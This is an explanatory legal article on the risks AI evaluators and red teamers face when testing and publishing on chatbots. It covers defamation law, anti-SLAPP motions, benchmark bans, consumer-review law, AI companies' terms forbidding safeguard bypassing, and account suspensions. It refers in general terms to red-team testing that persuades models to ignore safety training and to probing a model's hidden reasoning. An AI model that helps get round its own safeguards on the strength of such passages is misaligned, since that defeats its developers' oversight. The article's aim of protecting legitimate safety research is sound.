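AI evaluators are often tempted to make the kind of inference that lost the Ritter Sport case. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can recite the questions from a well-known benchmark word for word. If the evaluator then writes that "the company trained its model on the test to inflate its score," they are going beyond what they measured to claim what the company did and why. The model could equally have learned the questions from a website that someone copied into the training data.

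### The Defamation Act in England and Wales

The *Defamation Act 2013* requires a for-profit company to show that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove the statement's actual or likely effect and cannot rely on the damaging words alone. An AI company whose sales keep growing may struggle to prove serious financial loss. A startup that loses its only hospital customer the day after a bad report would find it much easier.

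If the company gets past this threshold, English law requires the tester to establish a defense. The Act's defenses include truth and honest opinion. For honest opinion, the tester must have expressed an opinion and indicated, at least in general terms, what it was based on, and an honest person must have been able to hold it on the facts that existed at the time. The defense fails if the company shows that the tester did not hold the opinion.

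*British Chiropractic Association v. Singh*, which predates the Act, shows how much can depend on whether a judge reads a sentence as fact or opinion. In a 2008 *Guardian* column, the science writer Simon Singh said there was "not a jot of evidence" that chiropractors could treat childhood complaints such as colic and asthma, and that the association "happily promotes bogus treatments". The association sued Singh personally. In 2009 a High Court judge ruled that he had stated as fact that the association knowingly promoted worthless treatments, so he would have had to prove it was dishonest. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2010. It read the words as Singh's opinion of the evidence and said that courts were a poor place to settle scientific controversies. The association dropped the case two weeks later, after the two sides had spent about £200,000 on the dispute over meaning.

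Tesla's case against the BBC depended on what viewers would understand from a test. In December 2008 the motoring program *Top Gear* drove two Tesla Roadsters hard around its track. The presenter, Jeremy Clarkson, said that although Tesla claimed a range of 200 miles, the car would run out of charge after 55 on the track. The film also showed people pushing a Roadster into a hangar, although Tesla said neither car had run flat. In 2011 Tesla sued for libel and malicious falsehood, the term in English law for product disparagement.

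The libel claim failed because the judge thought reasonable viewers would know that a car driven flat out on a track uses its battery faster than one on the road, and so would not conclude that Tesla had lied about the range. The judge also threw out the malicious falsehood claim because Tesla had not adequately explained how the alleged falsehoods had cost it money. The Court of Appeal upheld both decisions in March 2013. Neither court decided that the hangar scene was fair, so the case is little help to a tester who stages a failure. It is more useful to red teamers, who can make clear that they pushed a model much harder than ordinary users do.

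A tester who got a fact wrong may still have the public interest defense. It applies if the statement concerned a matter of public interest and the tester reasonably believed that publishing it served that interest. In 2025 the *Guardian* defeated a libel claim by the actor Noel Clarke using both this defense and the defense of truth. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses high profile libel claim* concludes from the case that thorough investigation and verification matter. An AI evaluator who scored carelessly or ignored the company's objections could easily lose this defense.

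### Peer-reviewed research and preprints

The Act's strongest protection for researchers covers statements on scientific or academic matters in a journal. To qualify, a statement must have had its scientific merit independently reviewed by the journal's editor and at least one expert before publication. A company can then win only by proving malice. Fair and accurate summaries have the same protection.

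No court considered this defense until June 2024, when the High Court ruled in *Harcombe v ANL* on a 2019 *Mail on Sunday* investigation of people who questioned statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. According to CMS's *Defamation update part two*, the judge held that reviewers must be independent of a paper's authors but need not be independent of the journal. He also held that a newspaper may rely on the defense when it summarizes a paper, since most people learn about science from the general press. The defense therefore protected the newspaper's summary of a study of statin use, but its public interest defense failed.

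Most AI findings first appear as blog posts or as preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before any review, and neither qualifies for the defense. If a journal accepts the paper eight months later, the defense covers the journal's version, but the company can still sue over the original post. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A review by the evaluator's colleagues or by another testing group does not count, however thorough, because the Act requires a journal.

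Many AI researchers publish their best work at conferences, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a conference's collected papers as a journal. A separate provision protects fair and accurate reports of scientific conferences anywhere in the world, along with copies and summaries of what those conferences publish. It could protect a journalist who accurately summarizes a published conference paper. It might also protect researchers who repost their own conference papers, but not a preprint released before the conference. This protection is also weaker, because a publisher can lose it by refusing a reasonable request to publish the company's reply.

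### Carmakers' lawsuits in China

China's Civil Code protects the reputations of companies as well as people. It generally excuses public-interest reporting unless the publisher fabricates or distorts facts, fails to reasonably check seriously false material supplied by others, or uses insulting language. The wording of the law gives careful reviewers fairly generous protection, but carmakers have done well in court.

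Tesla has sued customers and journalists in China and won nearly every time, according to AP's *Tesla has sued Chinese customers and journalists — and won almost every time* (2025). Zhang Yazhou said the brakes on her Model 3 failed before a 2021 crash that put her parents in the hospital. Tesla denied this and sued her. A court ordered her to apologize and pay more than $23,000, and Fortune (2025) reported that she was appealing.

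In June 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD announced that it was suing 37 online influencers, watching another 126 accounts, and offering rewards of 50,000 to 5 million yuan (about $7,000 to $700,000) for verified tips about defamation. BYD called the attacks organized but published no evidence of coordination, according to CleanTechnica's *BYD Is Suing 37 Influencers* (2025). That September, a court issued a final ruling that ordered an account that had long posted false and insulting material to apologize and pay 2.02 million yuan (about $283,000), according to ChinaEVHome's *BYD Wins First-Instance Ruling in Defamation Case, Awarded $280,000* (2025). Some of the material BYD sued over was clearly dishonest, such as edited footage of unrelated fires that one account used to claim that BYD cars had burst into flames.

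The case of the blogger "Long Ge Talks EVs" is more worrying for testers because it involved technical criticism. In May 2026 he lost an appeal against an order to apologize and pay BYD about $293,000. The Miami Herald reported that he then released a video admitting that he had no verified technical evidence for what he had said about repairs to BYD's batteries, motors and control systems. A court-ordered apology is weak evidence of whether the criticism was true. But a reviewer in China who publishes a technical claim without test records to support it risks a similar award.

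### Enforcing a judgment in another country

A company that wins a judgment abroad still has to collect the money, usually by going to court where the tester has assets. In the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010 often prevents collection. Congress passed it after a Saudi businessman won an English libel case against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies in England.

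Under the Act, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a Mississippi blogger. American defendants can also ask a court to declare a foreign judgment unenforceable before anyone tries to enforce it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation did so in 2017, after an Australian court ordered it to take down an article mocking a company's patent, and a federal court in California declared the order unenforceable.

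The Act covers defamation and similar claims about false or damaging speech, so it would not stop a company from enforcing a foreign judgment for breach of contract. It also does not protect money a tester keeps in a bank account in London or Shanghai. English courts can hear a defamation claim against someone based outside the United Kingdom only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it, which limits some of these suits at the outset.

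A judgment from one EU member state is normally enforceable in the others. The EU's highest court made an exception in 2024, after Real Madrid won €300,000 in Spain over an article in *Le Monde* and tried to collect in France. The court held that French courts must refuse enforcement to the extent that enforcement would manifestly breach press freedom. For judgments from outside the EU, the EU's anti-SLAPP directive requires member states to refuse enforcement when the lawsuit was abusive.

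None of these rules protects testers from courts in their own country. If an American AI company sued a London evaluator in London and won, it could collect there without any American judge reviewing the case.

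## Can a tester get a lawsuit dismissed before its cost decides the matter?

By 2003 Consumers Union had spent $5 million to $6 million on the *Suzuki* case without reaching a trial. A tester with less money might have withdrawn the review, however strong its defense. In American lawsuits even the winner normally pays its own lawyers, so a small organization can run out of money while proving that it did nothing wrong.

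Much of the expense comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In the invented example, the AI company could ask for every prompt, answer, draft and staff message about its chatbot. The nonprofit's lawyers would have to read all of it before handing it over, and its three employees might do little testing for months.

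Insurance can help, but media liability policies have limits, and legal fees often count toward them. A $1 million policy would run out long before a case like *Suzuki* reached a jury. The tester also has to buy the policy before the dispute begins. Consumers Union's president told *Fortune* that companies had sued the organization only 15 times since its founding in 1936 (Parloff, 2004). A new group that criticizes AI companies has no such record to show, and insurers may refuse to cover it, as The Midas Project says happened to it.

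### California's special motion

SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". California's 1992 anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant respond to a lawsuit with a "special motion to strike", usually within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The judge decides the motion in two steps.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected activity, which includes speech on a public issue. A report on the safety of a widely used chatbot should qualify. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning, which requires a legally sound claim and enough evidence for a jury to rule in its favor. A large AI company suing over a test result would normally need some evidence that the report was false and that the tester published it with actual malice.

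In state court, filing the motion stops discovery until the judge rules, although the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to legal fees from the plaintiff, while a plaintiff who defeats it recovers fees only if it was frivolous or meant to cause delay. These fee rules make it easier for a tester with little money to find a lawyer who will wait to be paid.

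A plaintiff cannot avoid the fees by dropping the case after the defendant files the motion. In *Order on Attorneys Fees* (2011), a California plaintiff withdrew claims for defamation and invasion of privacy without opposing the motion. The judge still had to decide whether the motion would have succeeded, and then awarded the defendant fees.

The law excludes most advertising. A company cannot use the motion to defend factual claims it makes to customers about a competitor's product in order to sell its own. The law probably would not cover an AI developer that published unflattering tests of a rival's model as part of a sales campaign, but it would cover a nonprofit that published the same tests.

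### *Sharper Image v. Consumers Union*

*Consumer Reports* tested the Ionic Breeze, a silent air purifier, in 2002 and 2003 and called it "quiet but ineffective". The retailer Sharper Image sold the purifier, and Ionic Breeze products made up 16% of the company's 2001 sales. Sharper Image sued in September 2003, alleging that the magazine had used bad testing procedures and knowingly published incorrect information.

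Consumers Union filed its special motion on October 31, and Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted it in November 2004. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed* (2004), she found that Sharper Image had too little evidence to show a reasonable probability of proving any of the statements false. She therefore did not need to consider what the testers had believed, the question that prolonged *Suzuki* for years.

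Sharper Image appealed, then withdrew the appeal and paid $525,000 for Consumers Union's legal fees and other costs. According to Boehland's *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union*, the case also revealed that the company paid a researcher a $6,000 monthly retainer for work supporting its sales of the purifier.

The defense cost about a tenth as much as the one in *Suzuki*, and the plaintiff eventually paid for it. But the judge took a year to decide the motion, and Consumers Union had to cover its costs in the meantime. A bill that size would leave a group with an annual budget of $600,000 almost nothing for testing.

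### Other states and the federal courts

Congress has not passed an anti-SLAPP law, and about a dozen states, including Alabama and Wisconsin, had none at the end of 2025. Some state laws are narrow. The 1994 law in Massachusetts, where Bose sued Consumers Union, mainly protects people who petition the government, so it might not cover an ordinary product review.

Federal judges also disagree about whether to apply these laws. When a company brings a state-law claim in federal court, the judge generally applies state law to the claim but follows federal procedure. The Ninth Circuit allows California's special motion. The appeals courts that cover New York, Texas and Georgia have refused to allow similar motions, because the federal rules already set out when a judge may end a case before trial and do not require a plaintiff to show it will probably win.

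Even in the Ninth Circuit, a tester gets less from the motion than in state court. If the tester disputes the company's facts, the company can usually get discovery before the court rules, which removes much of the saving. The Ninth Circuit held in *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025) that a defendant who loses the motion generally cannot appeal until the case is over. In state court the defendant can appeal immediately. In one California case, a trial judge let a homeowner's civil extortion claim proceed, and the appeal court told the judge to grant the motion and award the defendant fees.

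A tester cannot use the special motion against federal claims. A company that accuses a tester of violating the CFAA or the DMCA can keep pursuing those claims even if the judge strikes all the others, unless the tester defeats them under ordinary federal rules.

### *X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit with organizations in Washington and London, publishes research on hate speech and misinformation. In February 2023 it released "Toxic Twitter", a report on accounts that Elon Musk had restored after buying Twitter, which he later renamed X. The Center estimated that ten of the accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. Its researchers said they had collected the accounts' posts with an automated tool, a practice called scraping. For other publications they had used Brandwatch, a company licensed to analyze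 Twitter data. X alleged that they accessed Brandwatch with a login borrowed from one of its customers, the European Climate Foundation.

X sued the Center in July 2023, accusing it of breaching X's terms of service, which banned scraping without consent, and of violating the CFAA by using the borrowed login. Two further claims concerned X's contract with Brandwatch. X said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the Center's work, and claimed losses of "at least tens of millions of dollars". X called the research misleading but did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false.

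Breyer (2024), the federal judge who dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, concluded that X was punishing the Center for its speech. He held that collecting data for a report is protected activity, much like a journalist's newsgathering. X objected that nobody may break a contract just because they plan to publish something. Breyer replied that any wrongdoing mattered only at the second step, when X had to show that it would probably win.

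X failed at that step because of its damages. Its lawyers conceded that they had alleged no loss X would have suffered if the Center had scraped the posts but published nothing. Contract damages generally cover only losses the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement. The Center had opened its account in 2019, three years before Musk bought the company and restored the accounts. X argued that its terms had warned users that policies might change, but Breyer thought that reasoning would make almost any loss foreseeable. He added that courts do not normally award damages for reputational harm in a contract case.

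The judge dismissed the hacking claim under ordinary federal rules because X had not alleged the kind of technological harm the CFAA covers. Fortune (2024) reported that he also refused to let X rewrite its complaint.

An AI evaluator could rely on much of this reasoning, but Breyer never decided whether the Center had broken the terms of service or whether a ban on scraping for research is enforceable. Foreseeability would also be a weaker argument for someone who opened an account to test a chatbot and publish the results. The rule against reputation damages would still help. In the invented example, the company could claim the cost of answering the nonprofit's 2,000 prompts, but that would probably be small.

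X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at a hearing around the end of September 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's contract damages and another doubted that X could hold the nonprofits liable for publishing true information. No decision had been reported by early December. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, so testers can't yet treat the 2024 ruling as settled.

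### *X v. Media Matters*

In November 2023 X also sued Media Matters in Texas. Media Matters, a nonprofit, had reported that major brands' advertisements were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts, and Musk had promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Media Matters could not use the Texas anti-SLAPP law because the federal appeals court covering Texas had already ruled that the law does not apply in federal court. The trial judge let the case proceed in August 2024. X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore.

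Media Matters laid off more than a dozen employees in May 2024. *The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that Media Matters' legal bills, mostly for fighting Musk's company, had reached about $15 million. That is more than twice what the Samurai review had cost Consumers Union by 2003, before adjusting for inflation, and it would have ruined most AI evaluators.

Media Matters tried to move the dispute to San Francisco under a clause in X's own terms of service that named the courts there. By then X had been litigating in several places for 15 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). A California judge agreed to block X's case in Ireland, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on December 19, 2025, because Media Matters had waited too long (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025). An evaluator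 sued far from home by an AI company should therefore check the terms of service for a similar clause immediately.

### Dismissing a genuine claim

Early dismissal can be unfair to a company that has a good case but cannot yet prove it. Suzuki relied on Consumers Union's own videotape and on a former employee's account of what the editorial director had said, the kind of evidence a manufacturer rarely has when it files suit. X likewise argued in its case against the Center that it needed discovery to find out what the Center had known. Breyer answered that X first had to allege a loss for which the law allows damages.

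California's law reduces the problem by letting a judge permit limited discovery. A company also doesn't need the tester's private messages to show that a report is false, since it can test its own product. If it finds nothing wrong with the published results, it has little reason to search for malice. According to Tannenbaum, Kozinski accepted in his *Suzuki* dissent that a publisher must stand trial when the evidence could support a verdict, but saw no reason to impose the cost when the plaintiff was "doomed to fail". But discovery had already taken place in that case, so his argument does not fully answer the objection.

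An AI company that keeps records of a tester's account is in a better position than Suzuki was, because it can see every prompt, including those missing from the report. If the nonprofit in the invented example had discarded 8,000 safe answers, the company could show this without discovery. It would not have these records if the researchers had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

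### OpenAI's subpoenas

A special motion does not help someone subpoenaed in another party's lawsuit, because there is no claim against them to strike. The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 were in this position. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, learned of his subpoena on August 19 (Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

The subpoenas that reporters saw asked for information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. OpenAI also wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists, The Decoder reported. Six of the seven groups had no part in the Musk lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a brief supporting one side. Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said Encode had become part of the wider case by backing Musk early on.

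OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, since he was suing the company, but that does not explain why it needed a watchdog's correspondence with reporters on other subjects. The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, and the company must then ask a judge to order compliance. The judge can narrow or cancel a demand that is too burdensome. There is no widely reported ruling on whether these nonprofits had to comply.

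OpenAI did not sue the groups in connection with the subpoenas, and there is no well-known case of an AI developer suing an outside evaluator for publishing a test of its model. X's lawsuit against the Center is the closest comparison. Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X in 2025, but the Center's research was about X as a social network.

### The European Union's directive

The EU's anti-SLAPP directive, adopted in April 2024, sets minimum requirements that member states must write into their own law. Giufrè (2026), in *Italy's anti-SLAPP law*, lists the directive's main tools as early dismissal of "manifestly unfounded" claims, protection against judgments from outside the EU, and financial measures such as penalties for abusive claimants and recovery of the defendant's costs. Early dismissal is harder to get than in California, because a claim can be unlikely to succeed without being manifestly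 unfounded.

The directive applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element, because the EU passed it under its power over judicial cooperation between countries. Only 8.5% of abusive lawsuits in Europe have such an element, according to figures Giufrè cites from CASE, a coalition against these suits. The directive defines "cross-border" broadly, treating a case as domestic only if both parties are based in the same country as the court and everything else relevant also happened there. If an American AI company sued a Paris evaluator in France, the case would be cross-border. If the company's French subsidiary sued instead, the evaluator might have to argue that the model or the report had effects in other countries.

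France avoided this difficulty by covering domestic cases too. Italy's law excludes domestic cases and counts a case as cross-border only if the claimant and the target live in different states. Giufrè argues that this may breach the directive, and his organization plans to ask the European Commission to review the law.

Only seven member states had finished passing their laws by the May 7, 2026, deadline, according to *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026). Belgium's law took effect on June 22. On July 15 the Commission began proceedings against 14 states that had not reported complete measures. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) lists those states.

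| Progress in 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Final law by May 7 | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Unfinished on May 7, but not among the 14 states in July | Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| Commission proceedings opened July 15 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
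| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

Italy has since passed its law, but Austria still had only a draft on November 30. In an open letter published in *Austria* (Komarova, 2026), press-freedom groups welcomed the draft's coverage of domestic cases but criticized its penalty for abusive claimants. The government had cut the maximum from 100 times the value of the claim to three times. Until a country passes its law, a tester there generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

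The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom. An English statute of 2023 allows early dismissal only in cases about economic crime, so it would rarely protect a report on a chatbot's safety. Members of Parliament introduced two broader bills in June 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*, but both were private members' bills, which seldom become law without government support.

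## Can a contract or terms of service forbid testing or publishing?

A company that sues a tester for breach of contract, as X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, can win even if everything the tester published is true. It does not need to show actual malice or even carelessness.

The First Amendment does not necessarily protect a tester who breaks a promise not to publish. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), reporters at two Minnesota newspapers had promised anonymity to Dan Cohen, a campaign worker who gave them old court records about a rival candidate. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job, though everything the papers printed about him was true. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not block his claim, because the law on keeping promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had taken on the obligation themselves. Cohen eventually kept an award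 of $200,000.

A company may find it harder than Cohen did to collect damages. ABC reporters used false résumés to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion, filmed secretly, and broadcast a report accusing it of selling spoiled meat. Food Lion sued over the reporters' conduct, not for defamation. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that Food Lion could not recover losses caused by the broadcast without meeting the constitutional standard for defamation, and left it with $2 in damages. Cohen had lost a job, whereas Food Lion wanted compensation for harm to its reputation. A company can try to avoid this problem by naming a sum in the contract, which courts generally enforce if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely harm.

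### Benchmark bans in software licenses

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues wrote a set of standard tasks for databases, ran them on several products and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. In an interview with Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned DeWitt's department chair and told him, "You have to fire this guy." The university refused. Michael Stonebraker, who had helped create a rival database, also called to complain, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*.

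Oracle then changed its license to forbid customers from publishing performance tests without its consent. Most other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause", although DeWitt told Dyck in 2002 that IBM still had not. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) attributes the many published benchmarks that compare unnamed systems to the clause. Buyers can't use these results to choose a product because the systems appear only under labels such as "System X".

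Databricks, a data company, removed its own ban in November 2021, and its competitor Snowflake changed its policy soon afterward. The database company PlanetScale has also dropped its ban. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* quotes PlanetScale's new terms, which let customers publish benchmarks of finished features if they use a fair method, disclose everything needed to repeat the test, and let PlanetScale test their products in return. AI evaluators would find the disclosure condition difficult to meet, because the information needed to repeat a red-team test can include working attacks.

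Dicken adds that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative benchmarks. Oracle's developer license and Microsoft's licenses for recent versions of the SQL Server database have also required the vendor's consent to publish benchmark results. Such restrictions have occasionally spread beyond databases. In August 2018, Intel released a security update for its processors under a license that banned benchmarks. Customers wanted to know how much such updates slowed their computers, and Intel withdrew the ban within days, after public criticism.

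### *New York v. Network Associates*

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent. The ban appeared on its disks and download page under the heading "other rules and regulations". In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic. It included the company's Gauntlet product even though Network Associates had apparently refused permission. When Gauntlet did badly, the company complained and quoted the ban.

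New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Network Associates and took it to court. The company said it had never enforced the ban and had replaced it in 2001 with a suggestion that testers first check whether they had the current version. The state produced a license, printed that September, that still restricted benchmark results.

Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state in January 2003, finding the wording deceptive (*The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, FindLaw). The full license agreement claimed to contain all the customer's obligations but did not mention reviews. A customer who read both documents could therefore conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from an outside authority, such as the government. Shafer ordered the company to stop using the language and to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews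 again. Spitzer had asked for penalties of 50 cents per copy, but she postponed that question until the company had counted the copies.

The ruling did not make benchmark bans illegal. A vendor could state the same restriction plainly in the license itself, which would remove the judge's main reason for calling it deceptive. Shafer was a trial judge, so her ruling did not bind other judges, and Network Associates said it would appeal, according to Tech Insider's *Judge orders Network Associates to revamp license agreement* (2003). Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* noted at the time that several database researchers had considered challenging these bans but none had.

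### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress addressed the restrictions directly in the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. The Act followed, by a year, a Senate hearing on companies that used contracts to silence dissatisfied customers, according to ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*.

The Act applies to form contracts, which are standardized terms that a business uses when selling or leasing its goods or services and imposes on an individual who has no meaningful chance to negotiate. Terms of service that a customer accepts by clicking a button usually qualify. The Act excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so it does not help an insider critic who signed a confidentiality agreement at work. It also does not cover an evaluator who negotiated an access agreement.

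The Act voids any clause in a form contract that prohibits or restricts a customer's review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of the company's goods, services or conduct. The phrase "performance assessment" helps testers because it describes a benchmark better than "review" does. The Act also voids any clause that imposes a penalty or fee for publishing such an assessment or transfers the customer's intellectual property in it to the company, although the company may keep a non-exclusive license to use the text.

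The exceptions are broad. A company can still sue for defamation and can still forbid customers from disclosing trade secrets, confidential commercial information, private medical or personnel files, some law-enforcement records, and harmful computer code. It can also prohibit content that is unlawful, clearly false or misleading, unrelated to its products, harassing, sexually explicit, or "inappropriate with respect to race". Congress presumably had abusive customer reviews in mind, but a red-team report may quote a chatbot's racist or sexual answers as evidence. A company could argue that it may forbid testers from publishing those quotations, even if it may not stop them from publishing the failure rate.

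Offering a form contract with a void clause is illegal, even if the company never enforces the clause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act and can seek civil penalties. State attorneys general and other state consumer-protection officials can also sue, but they normally have to notify the FTC first and cannot sue a company while the FTC has a case against it. Customers cannot sue under the Act, but if a company sues them, they can argue that the clause is void.

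In 2019 the FTC brought its first cases based only on the Act, against a heating contractor, a flooring seller and a horseback-riding company. The flooring seller's contract threatened to charge critics up to three times the value of their order, according to a guide from NADA, the car dealers' association. A month later the agency acted against a vacation-rental company that demanded $25,000 for any review below five stars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Suppressing Customer Reviews Not Shore to Please the FTC*. All four companies had openly banned criticism. In December 2025 FTC staff sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies under a separate rule on fake and suppressed reviews, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues First Wave of Warning Letters Under New Consumer Review Rule* (2026).

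### What AI companies' terms forbid

The prohibited uses listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms do not include benchmarking. Both companies also assign users any rights the companies have in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic does so only for users who comply with its terms. The restrictions that affect testers mostly concern how people use the models. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

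| Company and version | Getting past safeguards | Competing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer terms, January 2026 | Banned | No using output to develop them |
| Anthropic, consumer terms, October 2025 | Banned | No developing any competing product or service |
| Google, general terms, May 2024 | Banned outside Google's own testing programs | No using AI-generated content to develop models |
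| Meta, Llama 3.2 license and policy, September 2024 | Banned | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| xAI, usage policy and consumer terms, 2025 | Banned without xAI's approval | Banned |
| Midjourney, terms of service, 2024 | Banned | No "competitive research" |

The restrictions in the first column cover much of red teaming. A tester who persuades a model to ignore its safety training has probably bypassed a safeguard, even if she reports the flaw to the company the same day. Using the API instead does not avoid the ban, since a June 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement also contained it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain it too.

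Automated querying is easier to do within the rules. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit automatically extracting output from its consumer services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or the company's permission. Midjourney's 2024 terms banned all automated tools. In the invented example, the nonprofit might have complied if it typed its 2,000 prompts by hand, but not if it ran a script on the consumer website. If its three employees shared one login, they also broke the account rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

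Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, has allowed customers to publish benchmarks on conditions much like PlanetScale's, but has required its consent for tests on behalf of large rival cloud companies. Midjourney's ban on competitive research could cover a comparison of image generators if the tester works for one of its rivals. Bans on building competing models seldom affect a group that only publishes scores. But some evaluators train a small model on a chatbot's answers to recognize unsafe ones, and a company that sells safety filters might call that model a competing product. Anthropic's commercial terms for API customers also ban building competing products, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

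An unusually broad clause in Anthropic's consumer terms forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to any detriment, "including reputational harms". A well-founded report that Claude gives dangerous advice would harm Anthropic's reputation. The clause appears in a list of forbidden ways to use the service, so Anthropic may have meant something narrower, such as using Claude to impersonate the company, but a tester cannot be sure of that from the text.

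Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, added another restriction, this one on abusive behavior toward its models (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) reports that the rule applies to extreme, deliberate cruelty, not criticism or legitimate testing, and that the main response is for Claude to end the conversation. A researcher studying how a chatbot behaves after prolonged insults would depend on that distinction.

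OpenAI's terms also require most claims to go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, though OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use. A California appeal court has held that the state's special motion does not apply in arbitration. A tester who might need the motion therefore has reason to opt out within the 30 days.

### Would the Act void these terms?

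No court or FTC decision appears to have applied the Consumer Review Fairness Act to an AI company's terms, so this analysis relies on the statute's wording. If a company's standard terms forbade a paying individual to publish test results without consent, the clause would very likely be void. The Act's exception for confidential information "obtained from a person" would not cover answers that a chatbot gives to any customer who asks. Congress used nearly the same phrase in the Freedom of Information Act, where the Supreme Court has interpreted "confidential" to mean information that its owner actually keeps private.

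The nonprofit has a weaker case than a researcher working in her own name, because the Act protects assessments by "an individual who is party to a form contract" and the nonprofit is an organization. If one of its employees opened the account personally, she could probably claim the protection. The Act may also not cover a free account, because the company must be using the contract in the course of selling or leasing something. Most chatbot companies sell subscriptions under the same terms as their free service, which helps the tester, but a judge could still decide that a free account isn't covered.

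Bans on testing methods are harder to challenge than bans on publishing. The company would argue that a rule against bypassing safeguards regulates what people do with the model and leaves them free to write about it. The tester would reply that nobody can assess a safety filter without trying to get past it, so the rule restricts performance assessments. The company has the better argument on the present wording, especially because the same rule applies to criminals who never publish anything. Anthropic's reputation clause is more vulnerable, because using it against an accurate review would mean objecting to the publication itself, which the Act protects.

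### Suspended accounts

AI companies have usually enforced their terms by closing accounts. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and they said Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people who do this research, so it cannot show how common suspensions were.

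Longpre and colleagues describe the case of Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of their paper. He and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney would produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees and had trouble opening new accounts because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney had some reason for concern, since making near-copies of film frames could infringe copyright. The company then added penalties for such research to its terms, they write.

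In September 2024, OpenAI emailed users who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla program that pays people for finding flaws in AI models, said he had received one of these emails and that it hindered his safety research.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act probably does not stop a company from closing a tester's account. It voids clauses that restrict or punish reviews and penalizes companies for offering such clauses, but it does not require a company to keep serving a customer. A clause threatening to close the account of anyone who publishes a bad review would probably be void as a penalty. But if the company closes the account under a general right to end service, without mentioning the review, the tester has no such clause to challenge.

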